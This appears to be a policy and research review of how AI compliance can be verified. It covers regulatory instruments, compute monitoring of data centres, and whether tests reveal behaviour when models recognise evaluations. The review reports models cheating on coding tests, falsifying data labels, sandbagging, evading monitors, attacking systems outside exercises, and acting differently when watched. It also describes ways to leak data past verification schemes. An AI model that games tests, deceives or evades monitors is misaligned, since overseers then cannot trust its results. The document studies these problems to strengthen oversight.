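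The inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and other national or international instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and four are included for comparison. For each row, it records what the instrument requires, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense, what evidence the instrument accepts, and what access that evidence requires. A row is green if independent verifiers can routinely check the claims, amber if they can check them partly or under special access arrangements, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale. Sixteen rows are amber and three are red. The red rows are the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment, California's SB-53, and SB-1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Singapore's framework and its AI Verify toolkit are part green and part amber, and one row, a UN resolution, has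 no colour.

This is a position paper, and the coding rests heavily on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement. They describe SB-53 as requiring developers to publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Neither duty mentions hidden objectives. Only in explaining the red colour do Seth and Sankarapu count the absence of hidden objectives among the claims that the law requires. The colours also do not follow strictly from the definition. Japan's guidelines, for example, are amber, although they assume only the access that outside evaluators already have. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts, and they refer to four red rows where the inventory contains three. Recoding five disputed rows did not change their overall finding, but this test kept their view that behaviour cannot support absence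 claims, which is the point a critic would dispute.

Their table of claims and evidence is more useful than the inventory, because a reader can check its reasoning without agreeing on how to interpret 21 legal texts:

| Type of claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is internal evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified inputs | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
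| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

In the first two rows of the table, Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for specific claims with moderate consequences. They rate Singapore's approach highly because it mostly tests claims of that kind. So they too limit what tests can prove without calling them uninformative. The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, though they list limits on catastrophic capability among the things that behavioural tests cannot establish. A model that can hide an objective during a test might also be able to hide a capability.

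Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on probabilistic evidence, which suggests that they could do the same for AI. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how these products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which they operate. Frontier AI does not yet have similar limits. This is a good reason for caution about models that operate freely, but a weaker one where a developer confines an agent to a few tools and permissions. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that such controls, if they hold, can bound the risk whether or not the model has a hidden objective.

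They also concede that many of the instruments may be meant to require a documented process rather than proof about the model. A regulator can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported its incidents, even if nobody can verify that the model is free of hidden objectives. If so, part of the audit gap results from a choice about what to regulate. They say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release, using behavioural tests alone, over two or three years.

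## Can outsiders tell what a data centre is running?

Even a regulator who only wants to check a developer's conduct needs to know which model the developer's computers ran, on what data, and whether they ran anything else. Optimists think outsiders could eventually establish these facts even about a rival state's data centres. Sceptics point out that the rival owns the machines, controls the building and can privately test any deception on a copy of the monitoring equipment.

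Baker and colleagues break the problem into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that they have the properties the rules require, such as a certain score on a safety test. It also has to confirm that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs, and that no other data centres exist that could run them. They conclude that states could eventually manage all four, but that much of the necessary technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attack. Their study, a working paper without formal peer review, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.

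### The six layers

They propose six largely independent sources of evidence, or layers, and think each could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully.

| Layer | What it records | What it could establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed certificates of the code, data and model used in each job | How a model or output came about, and that no job went unrecorded | Chips that resist tampering by their owner and their manufacturer |
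| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared jobs and leaves no room for large undeclared ones | Access to the links, and traffic that the verifier's equipment can decrypt |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions | Whether the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing done | Good estimates of what each job should consume, and trusted computers to re-run samples |
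| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees who can compare the declarations with what they know | Any type of violation, including a hidden site | Enough people knowing about the violation, and one of them being willing to talk |
| Staff interviews | Answers to questions within an agreed scope | Any type of violation, if accounts conflict | Staff being unable to lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and material from hacking | Any type of violation, possibly without the other state's cooperation | The agency's skill, and other countries' willingness to believe it |

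The chip features would give the most precise evidence, because the other layers rely on inferring a chip's activity from outside. A limited version of the certificates already exists as open-source software. But the security record of such hardware is mixed. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities in similar Intel and AMD technologies that became known in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

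Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers can attach them to existing chips and design them purely for security. They are less precise, however. The strongest taps would need access to links so close to the chips that manufacturers would have to redesign the networking hardware. Precise power accounting might need a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore think taps and sensors are best suited to agreements under which a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

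The layers that rely on people could start soonest, and whistleblower programmes are the closest to ready. Large models involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. The companies counted contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out people such as data centre builders. But it will get easier to keep a secret project's staff small as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

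People can also expose an attack on the hardware. Somebody has to find the flaw in a chip or swap the design at the factory, and each extra person involved might reveal the attack. This is a good argument for combining layers of verification. The argument is weaker when a state makes its own chips and keeps its engineers under surveillance, because that state could undermine the chip features, the whistleblower programme and the interviews together.

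Baker and colleagues found a plausible defence against every evasion they identified, but they expect that evaders could get round both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress.

### How one scheme would work

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the AI safety research organisation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines several of these ideas into one system and presents it as a draft for experts to criticise. Cankaya assumes that two rival states will each try to cheat or spy on the other without getting caught. One of the system's main parts is a device that monitors the links between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for this device.

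As in the Oxford scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, short strings commit the developer to its data without revealing them. Here the strings are hashes, computed from the data that pass over the monitored links. For a customer's request to a model, the process would be:

1. The request enters the data centre over a monitored link, and the model's answer leaves the same way. The device sees both as part of a continuous stream of data.
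2. The device computes a hash of each small section of the stream and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of whatever the device sends. The developer computes the same hashes itself to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
4. The developer keeps the original data, along with a list of which model and settings produced each output. The hashes commit it to this record, because altered data would no longer match them.
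5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside its own building.
6. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared computation and compare the result with the recorded output. They can also check whether the model was on an approved list.
7. The sealed group contains at least three separate systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They must agree before any result leaves the room.

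If the sample passes, the verifier learns little beyond that fact. In Cankaya's scheme, the weights, code, training data and customers' messages never leave the building, even in encrypted form, whereas the Oxford scheme would send such data to a neutral data centre. However, Cankaya's scheme needs a sealed room at each site, and a leak of even a few bits from one of these rooms could matter.

Hashes can also leak information about the text they cover. If a hash covered only one word, the verifier could find that word by hashing every word in the dictionary and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by making each hash cover more text, for example at least ten tokens (words or fragments of words).

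Both states need to trust only simple parts such as the optical splitters, not processors that the other made. The splitters are fused glass fibres that an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya chose this approach partly because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

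### What exists and what is missing

Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their device in software but not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Several of the parts do exist in forms that run at full speed. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt, and researchers at Rice University have built equipment that removes hidden signals from network traffic.

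Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. In a deliberately pessimistic estimate, the developer of a cluster with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

A more basic limitation is that the device monitors the boundary of the data centre, not the inside of the chips. It is meant to stop the results of a secret job from getting out, so it offers less protection if the useful result is very short. Guards and other sensors must also ensure that results can't leave by another route, such as a radio signal or the power lines.

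The largest known leak is through the model's own answers. If the re-run only has to match the original approximately, a developer can hide information in the small differences that the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits per token under the best published method of approximate checking. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

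The scheme is also easier to apply to inference than to training. For inference, the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, with little data crossing its boundary. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its fastest internal links. Engineers are still testing whether tapping those links is practical.

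### What 300 random checks can show

Suppose a data centre answered a billion requests last month and the developer falsified the record for 1 per cent of them. The verifier picks 300 at random and re-runs them. If every check of a falsified record exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The chance would be almost the same for a trillion requests, so random checks take little computing even at the largest sites.

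A sensitivity of 1 per cent would be enough for some rules. In the earlier example of a country with a million chips, 1 per cent of a year's work is 3.65 million chip-days, less than the 5.4 million that a training run of 10^26 operations takes. A rule covering smaller runs would need greater sensitivity. If the developer falsified only 0.1 per cent of the work, 300 checks would catch it 26 per cent of the time, and the verifier would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

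The sceptics' best objection is that honest developers would set off false alarms. If 0.1 per cent of re-runs fail to match for innocent reasons, an audit of 300 checks has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one mismatch (1 − 0.999^300). With weekly audits, an honest data centre would set off about 13 false alarms a year, and each could lead one rival state to accuse the other of breaking a treaty.

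Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a random memory error or a bug in the checking software, and that the verifier can't tell which from the mismatch alone. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts malfunction as an excuse, cheaters will use that excuse too. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He doesn't specify what those investigations would involve.

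Part of the answer is statistical. The verifier can wait for several mismatches before raising the alarm:

| Number of checks | Mismatches needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if 0.1% of honest work mismatches | Chance of catching a developer who falsifies 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.4% | 97% |

With 1,000 checks and an alarm at five mismatches, weekly audits would produce a false alarm about once in five years, so the method can still work with a modest rate of honest errors. But the calculation assumes that the verifier knows the honest error rate and that errors occur independently. A faulty software update could produce hundreds of errors at once. A developer that falsified only 0.1 per cent of its work would also be much harder to distinguish from an honest one with unusually many errors, so the honest error rate limits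 how small a violation the audits can detect.

### Making computation reproducible

Optimists also think that developers can eliminate most innocent mismatches. These arise largely because computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips split large sums between many small processors, and the order of addition can change with the number of requests the chips process together. A tiny difference may occasionally change which word the model produces next, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

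Cankaya argues that the order is not really random and that the developer can record what determines it. The record would include the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work is divided between chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and it can be logged as a single number. Another computer could use this record to reproduce the original result down to the last digit, even with different hardware.

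He has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using a program that imitates the chips' arithmetic but that he did not optimise for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published software that makes the output of one of its large commercial models reproducible. They call the loss of speed "supposedly minimal", which suggests they have not confirmed it independently.

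This is a strong reply to the claim that AI computations are inherently too noisy to check, but it is less conclusive about real data centres, where memory errors, lost records and software bugs would remain even if the arithmetic were exact. The 0.1 per cent in the example is an assumption, and the real rate could be much lower or higher. The rate matters for leaks as well as false alarms, since an exact match would leave a developer very little room to hide information in a model's answers.

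Cryptography might eventually make the sealed rooms unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data used in it. According to Cankaya, one chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips set aside from a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of a day's proofs failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. Cankaya treats this as a backup plan because frontier models are much larger and current proofs do not reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

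Even a perfect re-run confirms only that the declared model produced the declared output. Checking the model against an approved list is then simple, but deciding whether an answer was part of a banned activity, such as a covert influence campaign, takes judgement. Cankaya suggests having AI inspectors inside the sealed room make that judgement. How well they would resist text designed to mislead them remains an open question.

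### Sites that nobody has declared

Verifiers can only do random checks if they have a list to sample from. A secret data centre sends no hashes to anyone, so clean audits of declared sites, however many there are, provide no evidence about it, and verifiers have to find it before they can check it.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how data centres become harder to identify from outside as they get smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

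Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. Their main evidence comes from a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. They think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

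Within that range, they cannot rule out a hidden site large enough for the run of 10^26 operations on 60,000 H100s. The same run would take about a year and a half on 10,000 chips and nearly 15 years on 1,000. A single very small site is therefore little threat to a rule set at 10^26 operations, although several sites could share the work, and the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

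The main alternative to searching for buildings is tracking the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI dataset of 20.2 million AI chips, which links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain at most about a million chips, which is still more than 16 times the 60,000 in the example. Tracking would work better for future chips, because so few factories can make them. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the only remaining task would be to find the old ones.

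Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work if a developer spread its training over relatively small clusters, since neither depends on spotting a large building. Koopmanschap and Barten reply in effect that smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Both could be right about different cases, because a network of 50 small sites still needs a lot of chips and staff, while a single small site may need very few.

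### What governments can do in late 2026

A government with the necessary legal powers needs no new technology to demand a cloud company's records, send inspectors to a declared data centre and interview its staff. It can also set up a whistleblower programme fairly quickly. These measures can reveal how many chips a site has, who rents them and whether people's accounts agree. Methods that could establish exactly what the chips computed are still prototypes, simulations or designs, and no agreement between states uses them.

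The most prominent talks between rival states have not yet called for ways to check what a data centre is running. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House promised another exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's one-page statement was "light on details", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The published terms set no limits on either country's AI development and included no way to check compliance.

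Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, were modest. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved when the leaders met. That week the US government tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, and the White House had not yet published its own when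 CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

These talks provide evidence about political will but little about whether the technical methods would work. They do suggest one early use for the methods. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A record of network traffic that nobody could alter afterwards might help show which model sent the commands and when, though it would not prove what the people in charge had intended.

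### A pilot that could settle the dispute

Cankaya and colleagues propose a small demonstration with one server running a model, one monitoring device and one server for the checks. They estimate that developing the device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The demonstration would show whether the design works in hardware, but testing a single server in a laboratory would provide little evidence about false alarms in a busy data centre.

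To measure those, a developer could let an independent team monitor a few hundred chips that serve real customers. In the first phase nobody would cheat, and the team would re-run 30,000 randomly chosen requests. If all of them matched, the team could be 95 per cent confident that mismatches occur without cheating in less than 0.01 per cent of requests. At that rate, an audit of 300 checks would raise a false alarm less than 3 per cent of the time. If any did not match, the engineers would have to explain each mismatch, which would test whether anyone can tell an accident from a deception.

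In the second phase, attackers with the developer's full cooperation would falsify 1 per cent of the records in randomly chosen weeks. The auditors would have to identify those weeks without knowing how many there were. Another group would try to get secrets out of the sealed room. Both sides of the dispute should agree beforehand on what counts as success, for example catching the attackers in nine weeks out of ten with no more than one false accusation a year.

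The ability to find hidden data centres needs a separate trial. A cooperative government could compile a confidential list of its data centres with between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents and invite search teams to find them using satellite images, electricity records and public documents. The share they missed would replace the current limit, which is based on one image-recognition program and four small sites. Because nobody would be hiding the listed sites, the result would be the best that searchers could expect against a state that was hiding its data centres.

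If the mismatch rate under honest operation stayed near 0.1 per cent after months of repairs, the sceptics would be right that small violations can go undetected among the errors, and verifiers could enforce only rules against larger ones. If the rate fell below 0.01 per cent and the auditors caught the attackers, noise would no longer be a good reason to reject checks on declared inference. Training would need a separate trial with taps on the faster internal links, and its attackers should include people from a national intelligence agency.

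## What do tests show if a system may recognise them?

Even if a verifier could prove exactly which model a data centre ran, they would not know how that model behaves. Testing is the usual way to find out. Optimists think that testers can make tests realistic enough, and learn enough from a model's internal activity, to predict its behaviour in real use within useful limits. Sceptics think that frontier models now recognise tests too often for a good result to mean much. Testing also has limits when a model cannot tell a test from real use.

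### What a clean record proves

The 30,000 clean sessions that rule out a violation rate above one in 10,000 are an example of the statistical rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is one failure in 1,000, so a system used 10 million times could still fail up to 10,000 times. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million clean trials.

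Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, needed large samples when it examined GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified a label. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.015 per cent, but only for that task with that explanation.

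The rule also requires trials to be independent and to resemble the uses in question. Suppose a tester runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times, and each scenario triggers a failure either nearly always or never. The tester then has only 30 useful trials, not 3,000. Even if the tester sees no failures, up to 10 per cent of similar scenarios could be dangerous.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, argues that better models are harder to audit. The theorems concern calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90 per cent confident about a set of questions and gets 80 per cent of them right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Let ε be the model's error rate, m the number of questions with known answers, and L a limit on how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes. In the least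 favourable case, even the best estimate of the calibration error will be off by an amount of the order of:

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many questions because of the cube root. If the tester can choose questions by the model's confidence, the formula becomes √(ε/m), and halving the uncertainty takes only four times as many.

The formula gives a smaller uncertainty when the model makes fewer errors, so the slogan about better models needs qualifying. On MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions, Wang puts the uncertainty at about 0.028 for a model that gets 16 per cent of the answers wrong. For a model that gets 5 per cent wrong, it would be 0.016 to 0.018. The uncertainty grows only as a share of the error rate, from about a sixth to about a third. Wang also finds a threshold, close to the rule of three, where the sample size times the error rate (m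 × ε) is about 1. Below it, the sample contains less than one error on average, and no method can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate.

None of these theorems is about hidden objectives. According to one of them, access to a model's weights does little to improve an estimate of calibration, but it may be more useful in a search for a hidden objective. Wang's result about automated judges seems easier to extend to safety tests. Wang proves that a judge without known correct answers cannot, in the worst case, tell a well-calibrated model from a badly calibrated one. Many safety tests use a language model to grade another model's behaviour, so somebody should check a sample of the grader's verdicts against the facts.

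### Three scores from the same runs

A test result can also depend on how the tester scores it. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

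Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
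|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. They also suit different purposes. A company that wants honest work from the model would look at the first. A government worried about what a model could achieve by breaking rules might look at the last, although real tasks may not have the same loopholes as tests. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

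METR had detected the cheating, so this problem did not depend on the model concealing anything. But a regulator who received only the figure of 11.3 hours would not know about the other two figures. To verify a published score, an auditor therefore needs the scoring rule and the records of individual runs, as well as confirmation that the test took place.

### How often models recognise tests

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Most published figures on test recognition count how often the chain of thought mentions a test. These counts miss any recognition that the model does not write down, and they do not show whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. Many researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for recognising a test, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

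In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, traced such remarks through part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This stage came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's capabilities. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model had not simply started mentioning alignment tests everywhere. "Metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the task, increased in both kinds of test. It also increased where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

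Later models show higher rates of evaluation awareness in some tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's measurements for Claude Mythos 5.2, which come from the model's internal activity as well as its text.

| Model and setting | What evaluators counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Written remarks | 27.7% |
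| GPT-6 Astra, same tests and effort | Written remarks | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | Written remarks | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding work at OpenAI | Written remarks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same simulation | Written remarks | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs of recognition that a judge model linked to a choice | 43% |

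Comparisons between companies mean little, because the tests and the counting rules differ. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that technical choices can even change which model appears best at recognising tests. The choice of model used to produce the examples of real use that evaluators mix in with the tests accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in the measurements. Instructions that worked well for eliciting one model's ability to spot tests performed little better than guessing with others. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra is better evidence, because Apollo compared the two models on the same tests at the same effort.

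The simulated coding work suggests that a model is less likely to mention being tested when the test is realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had the new model, Astra, continue the unaltered conversations with simulated tools. When a judge model compared the original and Astra's version side by side, it mistook Astra's for the original 42.6 per cent of the time. A perfect simulation would score 50 per cent. Astra mentioned a test much less often here than in Apollo's scenarios, though still far more often than the 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from several models.

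In this simulation, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. The difference was about as large among tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the simulation, but recognition that it didn't write down could still explain some of the improvement.

### Does recognition make models look safer?

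Testers can check whether recognising a test changes a system's behaviour by varying only the signs that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, using a task that offers an easy chance to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The added sentence might also have worked as a hint to behave well. Even so, a tester who always included it would have seriously underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats in that task.

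Older models also respond to such cues. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that somebody might monitor their answers, by between 5 and 50 percentage points on average. This is a large effect, but the models were choosing between two written options, which is very different from working as an agent with access to real files.

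However, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction. The study compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

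The models' guesses about a test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8 per cent of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen did not assign these guesses at random, so the guesses may not have caused the whole difference. They also caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

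Recognition can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The OpenAI study is evidence against treating the first effect as a general rule, although theoretical arguments for doubting test results usually assume it. Verifiers cannot correct for recognition by applying a standard discount to good results. They would have to measure the direction and size of its effect for each kind of behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic has not published these measurements for Mythos 5.2, but it does report how often recognition appeared to influence a choice.

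The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult security exercises and checked whether it attacked systems outside the exercise. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the systems are simulated, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

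### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help a verifier interpret an ambiguous action. For example, a model that scores badly in a test may lack the ability or may be holding back on purpose. Its answers alone rarely reveal which, but its reasoning sometimes does. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of evidence valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

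A model's written reasoning is useful only if it shows what drives the model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which o3 could falsify records. Between late capabilities training and the released model, the falsification rate fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing about oversight while still taking it into account.

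In September 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less dependable as evidence. The Astra model's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to contain signs of misbehaviour. Astra also had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, and could complete more tasks without writing any. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without alerting the monitors, and it sometimes got past them in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside text about something else.

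These findings mostly show what Astra can do on request, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. Losing the reasoning as evidence matters most for subtle behaviour such as deliberate underperformance, which can look exactly like an honest mistake. It also weakens measurements of whether models recognise tests, since most of them depend on that reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways of auditing models that go beyond their written reasoning.

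METR had earlier found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice something worse. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This would be hard to test from the number of faults found alone. A developer can get better evidence by planting known violations in its records and counting how many its monitors catch, though the planted violations might be easier to spot than real ones.

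### Looking inside the model

The indistinguishability theorem applies to verifiers who have only behavioural evidence, so internal evidence might distinguish two models that pass the same tests. Researchers at Anthropic examined this in a blind auditing game in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, even where users would not want the result. They invented 52 quirks for this software, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and trained the model on artificial documents describing them. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

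Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This is direct evidence that access matters, although it comes from one model and four teams. It also does not show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams could search the training data for the artificial documents.

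Linear probes require less computation. A linear probe multiplies each of the numbers that describe a model's internal activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that a high total suggests deception.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception. They then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, in more realistic situations, including one where it concealed insider trading. They set the threshold so that their probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary, unrelated conversations. At that setting, it flagged 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers.

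Those results are good for a laboratory, but deception may be very rare in real use. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A verifier could use such a probe to choose which answers to investigate, but not to accuse a developer. The researchers judged the probe's performance insufficient as a robust defence.

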